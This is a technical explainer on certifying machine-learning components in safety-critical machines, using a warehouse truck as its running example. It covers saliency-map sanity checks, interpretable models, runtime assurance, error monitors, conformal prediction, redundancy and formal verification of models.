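A saliency map highlights the pixels in an image that seem to matter most to the output. The simplest version uses the gradient, $\partial S / \partial x$, which measures how much the class score *S* would change if pixel *x* changed slightly. Concept methods search the network's internals for something people can name, such as a high-visibility vest, and measure how strongly it affects the output.

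Rudin objects that saliency maps show which parts of an image a network used but not how it used them. In one example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog look essentially identical.

### Tests of whether explanations follow the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests that any explanation of a trained network should pass. In the first, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the saliency maps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new images, so its saliency maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

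The maps from plain gradients and a method called Grad-CAM changed when the researchers randomised the model's weights, so both methods passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible in their maps after the researchers had randomised many layers, although the pattern of pixels counting for and against the class changed almost at once. Anyone judging by eye could have mistaken these maps for good explanations. Some maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

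Later work supports the tests but limits what can be concluded from them. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that numerical measures of similarity sometimes differed from the visual impression, so a test's result can depend on the measure used. The type of image can also affect the result. Adebayo and colleagues found that methods that multiply by the input tend to reproduce its shape, especially for digits on an empty background.

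Some newer methods pass the sanity check. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes maps that change as the weights become random. These maps also pass a second kind of test, in which researchers delete the pixels that a map ranks highest, train a new classifier on what is left and check that its accuracy falls sharply. But the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the sanity check as only a necessary condition. A map that passes depends on the model in some way, but it may still leave out the reason the truck's detector missed someone.

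### What readability costs in accuracy

On tables of meaningful measurements, choosing a readable model often sacrifices little accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from reading the models and correcting the data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) examined modern generalized additive models (GAMs) in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) describe the results as strong evidence that interpretability does not have to reduce performance.

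Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, did best at regression (predicting a number). No method was consistently best at classification. Methods that search for especially compact models took much longer to train.

TabArena, a public benchmark, compares readable and opaque methods on the same 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, like those in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a default random forest has 1,000 points and a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of comparisons. The results below come from the October 2026 leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026). The percentages show how much lower the best method's error was, on average:

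| Model | Can people read it? | 38 classification datasets | 13 regression datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM, tuned | Yes | 1,268 (22.7%) | 1,105 (16.9%) |
| XGBoost (an ensemble of trees), tuned | No | 1,340 (20.5%) | 1,422 (11.3%) |
| Kumo-Tabular (a pretrained network) | No | 1,920 (5.7%) | 2,395 (0.7%) |

Based on these ratings, an EBM should beat XGBoost on about 40% of classification datasets but only 14% of regression datasets. Choosing the readable model therefore gives up little performance on classification and considerably more on regression. A tuned linear model does far worse, with 397 points on regression. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when many inputs interact at once, which likely explains some of the gaps.

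The gap to the best opaque models has also grown. The tree ensemble LightGBM was 37 points behind the leader in the original *TabArena* (2025) results and 547 behind by October 2026. Rudin suggested using boosted trees as the standard for whether a readable model is accurate enough, and that standard is now out of date.

Elo ratings can make small differences look large, because a method gets the same credit for a narrow win as for a wide one. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports average scores of 0.828 for XGBoost and 0.854 for TabPFN, another pretrained network, on 49 classification datasets. A certifier doesn't need the most accurate model anyway. If the EBM meets the performance requirement, being able to check every curve may matter more than the extra accuracy of an opaque model.

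Prototype networks are the main readable candidates for images. They compare parts of a new picture with stored parts of training pictures and add up the similarities, so they might classify a bird as a sparrow because its head and throat resemble stored examples. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) says that opaque models still typically perform better on images. *OPAL* (2026), however, reports that its own prototype method matched or beat the equivalent opaque network in 39 of 45 experiments and was 2.94 percentage points more accurate on average.

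That result removes much of the supposed loss of accuracy in telling similar categories apart, but people can read only the network's last step. A deep network still determines which parts count as similar, and people can't read how it does so. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, add that the prototypes in such networks tend to be repetitive. Prototypes also help least with the error that matters most for the truck. If the detector misses a kneeling worker because nothing in the picture resembles a stored example, the explanation is just a set of low similarities.

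### Mechanistic interpretability as certification evidence

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside a trained network. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) says that the understanding needed to prove useful properties of large, general systems is well beyond what the field can achieve. Researchers have, with great difficulty, used related methods to prove limits on the accuracy of a one-layer network on an artificial task.

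In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) analysed a network that locates the corners of a runway in images from four sources, including a flight simulator and satellite services. Under EASA's guidance, applicants should monitor how a system represents its situation, so the team broke the network's internal signals into 512 recurring features. They labelled the half that appeared most evenly across the four sources "contentful" and the rest "stylistic". A contentful feature might respond to runway markings, and a stylistic one to a simulator's textures.

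The network placed about 82% of its reliance on contentful features. A second network, trained without the first one's pretraining, scored about 80%, but its median error was 3.2 pixels, against 1.9 for the first. Valentin and colleagues warn that errors above two pixels can put the aircraft's estimated position off by hundreds of metres. A certifier who relied on these percentages would have had almost no reason to reject the worse network.

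The features did help to detect unusable images. A simple classifier using only 34 of them scored the image with a runway higher than the image without one in 96% of random pairs. This is promising, but the test was easy because the runways had been deliberately removed. Valentin and colleagues say that certification would also need a specification of which features should be contentful, an analysis of what the features leave out, and evidence that they stay stable after retraining. They also note that if all four sources showed clear skies, a feature that depended on clear skies would wrongly count as contentful.

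*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) raises a more general concern about methods that replace part of a network with a version people can interpret. Small changes to the input can make that interpretation misleading. For now, mechanistic interpretability can help engineers find faults and may support other evidence, but a certifier can't accept it as proof that a network is safe.

### Readable models in the truck

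The braking tree should stay readable. EBMs lost accuracy on regression benchmarks, but this task has only a few inputs and well-understood physics. Engineers can also measure any loss of accuracy in each leaf. If 20 leaves are too coarse, they can try a formula or an EBM with a joint term for load and floor before considering an opaque ensemble.

No fully readable model can currently replace the person detector. If its engineers use saliency maps to look for shortcuts, an assessor should ask whether the chosen method passes the randomisation tests. Sensible-looking maps are a reason to keep testing the detector but not to approve it.

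Rudin's milder rule is most useful for the route planner. Any reviewer can read the code for an ordinary shortest-path search with a penalty for busy aisles. If the learned planner saves only a few seconds per trip over this search, the engineers have little reason to defend it. If it saves much more, they can use it within its fixed limits, where a reviewer doesn't need to know why it chooses one permitted route over another.

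## Surrounding the model with checks

Ordinary code keeps the route planner within permitted aisles and speeds, so a reviewer can approve the truck without understanding the planner. Some engineers would treat every opaque model this way. They would surround the model with a simpler part that can override it, and certify that part by conventional methods rather than try to show that the model is always right. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, also describes an architecture that tolerates failures as preferable to improving the AI alone.

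*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a check of this kind saved a pilot. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The method works the same way whether a person or a neural network is flying.

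### Limits on what a model can do

The simplest check is a supervisor that enforces limits:

1. The model proposes an action, such as a speed.
2. Ordinary code works out which actions are safe at that moment.
3. If the proposal is safe, the supervisor passes it on unchanged.
4. If not, the supervisor replaces it with the nearest safe action.

For a single number such as speed, this means

$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in S(x)} \left| u - u_{\text{des}} \right|$$

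Here *u*<sub>des</sub> is the action the model outputs, *x* is the current state of the machine, *S(x)* is the set of safe actions in that state, and *u*<sub>act</sub> is the action the machine takes. If the planner outputs a speed of 2 metres per second in an aisle where the limit is 1, the motor is commanded to run at 1 metre per second. The certifier has to examine the code that computes *S(x)*, but not the planner.

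TR 5469 warns that a model with very tight limits ends up behaving like its limiter, so the designers might as well have left the model out. Fixed limits also work badly for anything with momentum, such as a heavy truck, because by the time it exceeds a limit, it may be too late to correct it.

Hobbs and colleagues deal with momentum by distinguishing two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no rule now. The safe set, *C*<sub>S</sub>, contains only the states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules for ever:

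$$x(t_0) \in C_S \;\Rightarrow\; x(t) \in C_S \quad \text{for all } t \ge t_0$$

Suppose the truck is carrying three tonnes on a wet floor and needs 2.7 metres to stop, and a person is 2 metres ahead. The truck hasn't touched anyone, so it is still in the constraint set. But it is outside the safe set, because no command can now prevent a collision.

### Switching to a fallback controller

The Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered, uses the safe set to decide when to take control away from a model. It pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple, verified one:

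1. The unverified controller drives the machine.
2. At short intervals, a monitor predicts the state the machine will have reached by the next check.
3. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from that state, the unverified controller carries on.
4. If it couldn't, the fallback takes over immediately.

At 2 metres per second, with ten checks a second, the truck travels 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor must therefore switch to the brake as soon as the clearance falls below 2.9 metres. If the monitor waited until the clearance fell below 2.7 metres, the truck could have only 2.5 metres left at the next check.

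*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the fallback only has to maintain or restore safety, not match the main controller's abilities. A brake can therefore be the fallback for a planner that has information about the whole warehouse. Engineers can also retrain the model without repeating the proof for the fallback, which is a large practical advantage for software that changes often.

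The fallback limits how well the machine can perform. If engineers multiply the 2.7 metres by a safety factor of 1.5, the truck brakes for anything within about 4 metres and may hardly move in a crowded aisle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in mobile robots. Its system calculates the safe region for the current conditions and chooses among several fallback controllers, which gives the unverified controller more freedom. The system stayed safe when the researchers injected faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

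These guarantees hold only if the engineers' model of the machine is accurate. Worn brakes shrink the safe set, and a monitor that still uses the old braking figure will switch too late. The machine must also be able to reach a safe state. A fallback is harder to design for an aircraft, which has to keep flying, than for a truck that can stop in an aisle. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some confidence in the main controller, even with run-time assurance. If the planner triggered the brake every few minutes, the warehouse's managers would soon want the monitor loosened.

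### Safety nets for known errors

Sometimes engineers have a complete table of correct answers and use a neural network only to compress it. They can then find every mistake the network makes on the table and store the corrections. This is called a safety net, and engineers build one as follows:

1. They train the network to reproduce the table.
2. They run it on every entry and compare its answers with the correct ones.
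3. They store each input it gets wrong, together with the right answer.
4. In operation, the system searches the stored list first and uses the network only if the input isn't there.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, tested this on two simplified, open-source collision-avoidance systems for aircraft. HCAS advises pilots to turn, and VCAS advises them to climb or descend. Both imitate early prototypes of the ACAS X family, whose tables need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a current flight management computer has about 512 MB.

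| | HCAS (turns) | VCAS (climbs and descents) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Combined memory | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

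The combined systems agree with their tables on every entry. The engineers want the network to memorise its training data, which is normally a bad sign, because the table contains every input the system will accept. A less accurate network would need more memory for corrections, but the combined system would still match its table. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several of EASA's learning-assurance objectives, including the one on generalisation, since no error is left to estimate.

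The guarantee covers only the points in the table, which form a grid. Real aircraft fly between those points, so the system rounds each situation to the nearest one. The original systems interpolate between neighbouring points, so their advice can differ. An earlier safety net for ACAS Xu, the version for drones, used formal verification to cover continuous regions of inputs, but over a smaller range of situations.

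The comparison with 4 GiB overstates the memory saving, because that figure is for a far more detailed system. An ordinary array with one byte per grid point would hold all the HCAS advice in about 2 MiB and all the VCAS advice in about 35 MiB. Both arrays are smaller than the safety nets. Christensen and colleagues estimate that better encoding would cut the VCAS net to about 20 MiB, making it smaller than the array. Compression could matter more at full scale, where they expect about 1.2 billion states for one part of ACAS Xu, but they haven't built a net at that scale.

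The method is still attractive for a certifier wherever a complete table exists. Nobody can write one for the truck's person detector, because even a black-and-white image of 100 by 100 pixels has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and somebody would have to label each one.

### Why perception is harder to check

A supervisor can check a speed limit by comparing a wheel sensor's reading with the limit. But it would have to recognise people to check whether an image contains a person, and the designers gave that job to the network because they couldn't write a rule for it.

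Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by checking something easier. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use lidar, which measures distances with laser light, to check whether anything solid is in a car's path, whatever it is. Their conventional algorithm is certain to detect an object at distance *x* if its height *y* satisfies

$$y \ge kx + b$$

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. If *k* were 0.05 and *b* were 0.1 metres, the algorithm would be certain to detect anything at least 0.3 metres tall from 4 metres away. Someone lying flat might be lower than that, so the truck would have to drive slowly enough to stop after detecting them at a shorter distance. The formula therefore also determines a maximum safe speed.

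The team tested the idea in a driving simulator by making a car's neural network miss a stationary obstacle. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the lidar check and in none with it. When they moved the obstacle to the next lane, the check made the car stop unnecessarily in nine of ten runs. Letting the safety software use the network's estimate of the lane boundaries reduced this to three.

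Safety standards normally forbid a check from relying on unverified output from the model. Bansal and colleagues prove that an exception is acceptable when lane detection and obstacle detection don't feed into each other, assuming the lanes are correct. But in their experiment, both outputs came from one network with the same sensors. A flaw in the network's shared layers could corrupt both at once, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

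The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles are either stationary or moving away. The truck's engineers would need a separate argument for a worker who steps out from behind a shelf. They also have to let the truck approach pallets, which are solid objects in its path, and the lidar can't tell a pallet from a person crouching beside it. If they use the camera network to tell the two apart, they need a way to detect when it is wrong.

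### Estimating when a network is wrong

The cheapest warning sign is the network's own confidence, the highest probability it gives to any class. Engineers can calibrate this figure with temperature scaling. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class and then converts the scores *z* into probabilities. Dividing every score by a constant *T* makes the probabilities less extreme if *T* is above 1:

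$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If the detector scores "no person" at 4 and "person" at 0, its confidence that the aisle is empty is 98% with *T* = 1 and 88% with *T* = 2. Engineers choose *T* on labelled images so that, on average, the stated confidence matches the share of correct answers.

Calibration makes the confidence score meaningful, but it doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes that temperature scaling, a calibration method, leaves the ranking of confidence scores unchanged. If a network's failure to detect a person ranked among its most confident answers before scaling, it still does afterward.

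An ensemble trains several networks on the same task and measures how much they disagree. If five networks put the probability of a person at 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.64, and the wide spread is a reason to slow down. But disagreement can't reveal an error that all five make, and networks trained on the same images often make the same mistakes.

Out-of-distribution detectors can use several methods to identify inputs unlike the training data. One measures the distance from an image's internal features to those of the nearest training images. Another uses simple properties of the image, such as brightness.

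However, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that networks get many unusual images right and some ordinary ones wrong. In one example, brightening a set of test images lowered a network's accuracy from 94% to 80%. A monitor that rejects all the brightened images discards four correct answers for every error it catches, while one that accepts them all lets every error through. Guérin and colleagues recommend judging a monitor by whether it catches the errors of the particular model it watches.

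Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, criticise the methods even as detectors of unusual inputs. A network may have low confidence when it classifies a half-hidden worker, although its training set was full of them. It may also classify a mannequin as a person with high confidence, despite never having processed an image of one. A check based on uncertainty would then flag the worker and miss the mannequin. Li and colleagues found that larger models and more data didn't remove the problem.

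### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction makes a classifier return a set of possible labels, with a guarantee on how often the set contains the right one. For the person detector, it works like this:

1. Engineers set aside *n* labelled images that the network didn't train on.
2. For each image, they compute a score, which is 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label.
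3. They choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, the system keeps every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 999 images and an error rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th score. If that score is 0.93, the system keeps any label with a probability of at least 7%. When the network gives "person" 10% and "no person" 90%, both labels stay in the set, and the truck should treat the aisle as possibly occupied.

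The coverage guarantee is

$$\Pr\left[\, Y \in C(X) \,\right] \ge 1 - \alpha$$

where *X* is the new image, *Y* is its true label and *C(X)* is the set of labels. This holds for any network, however bad, because a bad one simply returns more sets with both labels. The proof needs one assumption, called exchangeability, which means that the new image and the 999 others could have arrived in any order with equal probability. The new image's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990.

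Exchangeability fails when the warehouse changes its lamps or uniforms, which is when engineers most need a guarantee. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a small study of a related certificate for image classifiers, states that its certificates don't extend to shifted data. Sample size can also be a problem, as the study's methods based on distance from the training data couldn't certify a 5% target with 250 images.

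The guarantee is also an average over all images. If 2% of the images show someone kneeling, the system could leave "person" out for half of those images and still reach 99% coverage. Engineers can set a separate threshold for images with people. That protects people on average, but those who kneel could still be at greater risk than those who stand.

### How often monitors catch real errors

Researchers usually compare detectors by their AUROC. According to *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026), this is the probability that a detector ranks a random unusual input above a random ordinary one. Researchers can also compute AUROC for errors, where it is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer above a random correct one. Guessing scores 50% in both cases.

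The two versions can differ widely. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), a study of 56 versions of the image network ResNet-50, reports that a nearest-neighbour detector scored 88% on unusual inputs but only 63% on the network's errors. GRAM, another method, scored about 90% on unusual inputs but 50% on errors, which is no better than chance. Plain confidence did best on errors, at 85%. If a supplier quotes only the result for unusual inputs, a certifier learns almost nothing about whether the monitor will catch mistakes.

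Confidence alone misses errors that the network makes confidently. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, combine it with a measure of how typical an image's features are for the class the network has chosen. Their method matched or beat confidence alone in 382 of 385 comparisons under shifted conditions. Its gains over confidence alone were largest on natural shifts, such as ObjectNet's photographs of household objects at odd angles. This is encouraging because earlier evaluations had found that elaborate scores rarely beat plain confidence. But a monitor can beat confidence and still miss too many errors for a safety function.

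Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured this more directly with a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. They tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain. Another looked for images with unusual brightness, saturation or detail, and the last looked for unusual signals inside the network. Per 1,000 images, the results were:

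| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Image properties | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Signals inside the network | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Combining the monitors helped because they caught largely different errors. Together they still missed more than half of the errors, and three of every four images they rejected were fine. The network's error rate was high partly because the test required its box to match the real runway closely. A better network would make fewer errors, but that wouldn't by itself make the monitors better at finding them.

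The team also altered the images to imitate bad weather and faulty cameras. With slight random noise, the image-properties monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all images. With a moderate frosted blur, the network got 38.6% of images wrong, and the two monitors that use the image caught fewer than a third of those errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors reject too many correct answers for use in safety-critical systems.

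### The arithmetic of false alarms

Much better monitors would still raise many false alarms, because correct answers greatly outnumber errors. Suppose the truck's detector is wrong on 1% of frames, and its monitor catches 90% of errors and raises a false alarm on 5% of correct frames. For 10,000 frames, this gives:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong | 90 | 10 | 100 |
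| Detector right | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 15% of the alarms are genuine. At ten frames a second, 10,000 frames take less than 17 minutes, so the truck would have a false alarm about every two seconds. If every alarm triggered the emergency brake, the truck would be useless.

The ten missed errors matter more for safety. The monitor cuts the rate of undetected errors from 1% to 0.1%, but that still leaves 36 wrong frames an hour with no warning. Engineers could make the monitor more sensitive to catch more errors, but it would also raise more false alarms. Waiting for several alarms in a row removes brief false ones but delays the response to real errors.

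The truck can respond to an alarm by slowing down instead of stopping. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so slowing from 2 metres per second to 1 would reduce the truck's braking distance from 2.7 metres to about 0.7. A false alarm would then delay the truck only a little, and after a genuine one the conventional brake would be much more likely to stop the truck before it reached anyone.

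### Two networks with the same blind spots

Engineers have long used redundancy to make reliable systems from unreliable parts. If two channels each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or 0.01%. For two channels with the same failure rate *p* and a correlation ρ between their failures, the formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\, p(1-p)$$

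With *p* = 0.01 and ρ = 0.5, the probability that both channels fail together is about 0.5%, half the probability that a single channel fails. If the channels were independent, it would be one hundredth of the single-channel probability.

Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, measured shared errors in small networks that read handwritten digits. Two similar convolutional networks (a type designed for images) got 42 and 49 of 10,000 test images wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have failed on about 0.2 images on average. Their results imply that both failed on 24, a correlation of roughly 0.5. On 21 of those, both gave the same wrong digit, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the errors.

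Using a different type of network hardly helped. When Doran and Reif paired the network that made 42 errors with a fully connected one, the two gave the same wrong digit on 19 images instead of 21. Disagreements rose from 46 images to 158 because the second network was less accurate. In another test, they divided the 60,000 training images between two copies of a network and added their outputs. The pair got 99.57% of the test images right, while a single network trained on all the images got 99.58%.

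These experiments are old and used tiny networks, so the exact correlations won't hold for a modern person detector. But the likely cause still applies, which is that some images are hard for any classifier. A badly written 4 looks like a 9 to most networks, and a worker in grey overalls against a grey shelf is hard to find in any camera image.

TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity, which can come from using different teams, training data, labelling rules or sensors, among other things. It lists many measures of diversity but sets no required amount. For the truck, a different kind of sensor is the most promising choice, because grey overalls don't hide a person from a laser scanner. Steam or thick dust could still make both the camera and the scanner fail, so the engineers should measure how often both fail on the same scene before multiplying their failure rates.

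### Checks for the truck

The route planner suits this approach best because its limits are simple rules and an ordinary shortest-path search can take over if the planner returns no valid route.

The braking tree is different because it is part of the check. The monitor uses the stopping distance the tree predicts to decide when to brake, so if that distance is too short, the fallback starts too late and nothing else corrects the error. Engineers therefore have to verify the tree itself. They can also compare its prediction with the actual distance after every routine stop, which would reveal worn brakes before an emergency, and lower the truck's speed limit if stops become longer than predicted.

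The laser scanner and a certified brake should remain the fallback for the person detector, with the camera network slowing the truck early. The network's error monitor can reduce the speed further but shouldn't operate the emergency brake. Close to a pallet, where the scanner can't distinguish the load from a person, the designers can limit the truck to the 0.3 metres per second that ISO 3691-4 allows when person detection is muted. Neither an error monitor nor a second camera network would currently give a certifier enough reason to approve removing the scanner and relying on cameras alone.

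## What can be proved about each family of models

A monitor can only estimate when the truck's person detector is wrong. A proof would rule out errors across a range of inputs, so a certifier needs to know which models allow such a proof. The schemes disagree about whether the choice of technique matters. EASA treats the braking tree and a deep network alike if they have the same authority, but they can fall into different classes under TR 5469. Rudin prefers models people can read.

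Engineers can prove different things about each family, depending on the model's mathematical form and number of inputs. A model is sometimes easy to verify even though nobody can read it.

### A model, a range and a property

A proof needs a model *f*, a range of inputs *D* and a property *P* that the output should have. The claim is then

$$\text{for every } x \in D:\quad P(x, f(x)) \text{ is true}$$

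For the braking tree, *D* could be every load from 0 to 3 tonnes on a wet or dry floor. *P* could be that the predicted distance is at least as long as the physics of the brakes requires.

A verifier is a program that checks such a claim and returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the property) or no answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two standard terms for judging verifiers. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Incompleteness wastes engineers' time, but certifiers depend mainly on soundness because an unsound verifier can lead them to approve a dangerous model.

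Most perception tasks have no usable *P*, because nobody can define, for example, a person in terms of pixels. Slides from the Topos Institute (2025) divide a proof about a machine with learned perception into three parts. The first shows that the machine is safe if its perception is correct, and the second shows that the network has some property stated in terms of its raw inputs. The third must connect the first two, and the slides leave open how to do this.

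Researchers therefore usually prove local robustness instead. They take a test image *x* and show that the label stays the same for every image *x′* close to it:

$$\lVert x' - x \rVert \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

ε is the largest change allowed, either to each pixel or to the image in total. Nobody has to define what a person looks like, because the expected answer comes from the test image.

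This property is much weaker than it sounds, because it covers only small changes to images that engineers already have. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one benchmark from the field's annual competition that tests image classifiers against camera movements of around a hundredth of a millimetre. A truck's camera moves more than that whenever the truck crosses a joint in the floor.

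A model can also be provably robust on inputs it misclassifies. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, certified a network that sorts particle-physics data into two classes. About 83% of the 500,000 test points were provably robust, but only 63% were both robust and correctly classified. The other 20% were misclassified, and the proof guaranteed that small changes to the input would not correct the mistake.

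Some researchers get closer to a real specification by putting an image generator in front of the network. In one VNN-COMP benchmark, the generator draws a car at a chosen distance, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings. Verifiers check whether a second network estimates the distance correctly over a range of those five inputs. The property concerns distance instead of pixels, but the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so it doesn't apply to fog if the generator never draws a car in fog.

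### Linear models and single trees

Linear models are the easiest case. If each input can change by at most ε, the output of a model with weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ can change by at most

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + \dots + |w_n|)$$

With weights of 0.5 and −2 and an ε of 0.1, the model's output can change by at most 0.25. This bound is exact because some input in the range produces that change. The calculation takes one pass through the weights, so it is feasible even for a model with a million inputs.

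A single decision tree divides its inputs into boxes, one per leaf, and gives the same output everywhere in a box. To prove a limit on the output over a range of inputs, a program checks every leaf whose box overlaps that range. To prove that the tree never predicts a shorter braking distance for a heavier load, the program compares pairs of leaves, at most 190 for the truck's 20-leaf tree.

The same check on a tree with 5,000 leaves involves about 12.5 million pairs, which an ordinary computer can handle quickly. No assessor could read that tree, but a proof could still support putting it in Class I under TR 5469. But a proof covers only the stated property. Someone reading a small tree might notice a fault that nobody thought to specify, such as a leaf based on a mislabelled test.

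### Tree ensembles

Ensembles lose this advantage because their trees interact. Suppose two trees each predict part of the braking distance:

| | Load up to 1.5 tonnes | Load over 1.5 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Tree A | 1.2 m | 0.9 m |
| Tree B | 1.0 m | 1.3 m |
| Total | 2.2 m | 2.2 m |

A quick method adds the largest output of each tree and gets an upper bound of 2.5 metres. This bound is sound but too high, because no single load produces the largest output in both trees. If the program splits the load range at 1.5 tonnes and bounds each part separately, it gets the true maximum of 2.2 metres.

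In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially. A logic puzzle called 3-SAT shows why. It consists of many clauses, each of which names three true-or-false variables and is satisfied if at least one has the required value. A tree with four leaves can check one clause and output 1 if it is satisfied. With one tree per clause, the outputs can add up to the number of clauses only if some assignment solves the whole puzzle. A fast general method for proving limits on such sums would therefore also quickly show which puzzles have no solution, and nobody knows a fast general way to do that.

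Real ensembles can be much easier to verify than this. A small input range crosses few of the trees' thresholds, so each tree can reach only a few leaves. Engineers can also build a property in during training. If they require that no tree's output falls as the load rises, the total can't fall either, and the proof takes one line however many trees there are.

### Kernel methods and nearest neighbours

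A support vector machine with a straight boundary is a linear model and just as easy to verify. Many support vector machines use curved boundaries instead, with a score such as

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i a_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - s_i \rVert^2}$$

The points $s_i$ are training examples that the algorithm kept, and each one raises or lowers the score nearby. The constant γ controls how quickly its influence fades with distance. Calculus gives a limit on how steep the whole function can be:

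$$\text{slope} \le \sqrt{2\gamma / e}\; \sum_i |a_i|$$

With γ = 0.5 and weights whose absolute values add up to 10, the slope is at most about 6.1. An input with a score of 3 therefore keeps its label under any total change below 0.49.

The calculation takes one pass through the stored weights, but its limit is pessimistic because it assumes that every stored point has its steepest effect at the same place. A verifier can get a less pessimistic result by dividing the input range into boxes and bounding the score in each. With each input divided into ten parts, five inputs give 100,000 boxes, while a small image of 784 pixels gives 10⁷⁸⁴. Close verification of kernel methods is therefore practical for a few sensor readings but not for images.

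The average prediction of a Gaussian process has the same form, so the same methods apply. But its uncertainty intervals, such as a 99% interval, hold only if the assumptions behind the process are right, including how smoothly the quantity varies. If braking distance changes abruptly at a painted line on the floor, a process based on the assumption of smooth changes may give an interval that is too narrow. The standard fitting method also becomes slow with large datasets, since ten times as many examples take about 1,000 times as long.

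A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. Suppose the closest example labelled "person" is at distance $d_1$ and the closest with another label is at distance $d_2$. The label stays "person" for any change smaller than

$$\frac{d_2 - d_1}{2}$$

because the change can bring the second example closer and push the first one away by at most its own size. With distances of 1.0 and 1.6, the safe change is 0.3. One pass through the training data is enough, whatever the number of inputs. But distance between pixels is a poor guide to what a picture contains, and if engineers measure distance between a deep network's internal features instead, they also have to prove how far those features can move.

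### Neural networks

Most networks that researchers verify use ReLU units. A ReLU unit is on when the weighted sum of its inputs is positive, and it then outputs that sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs 0. Once a verifier fixes the state of every unit, the network becomes a linear formula. But 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is too many for any computer to try.

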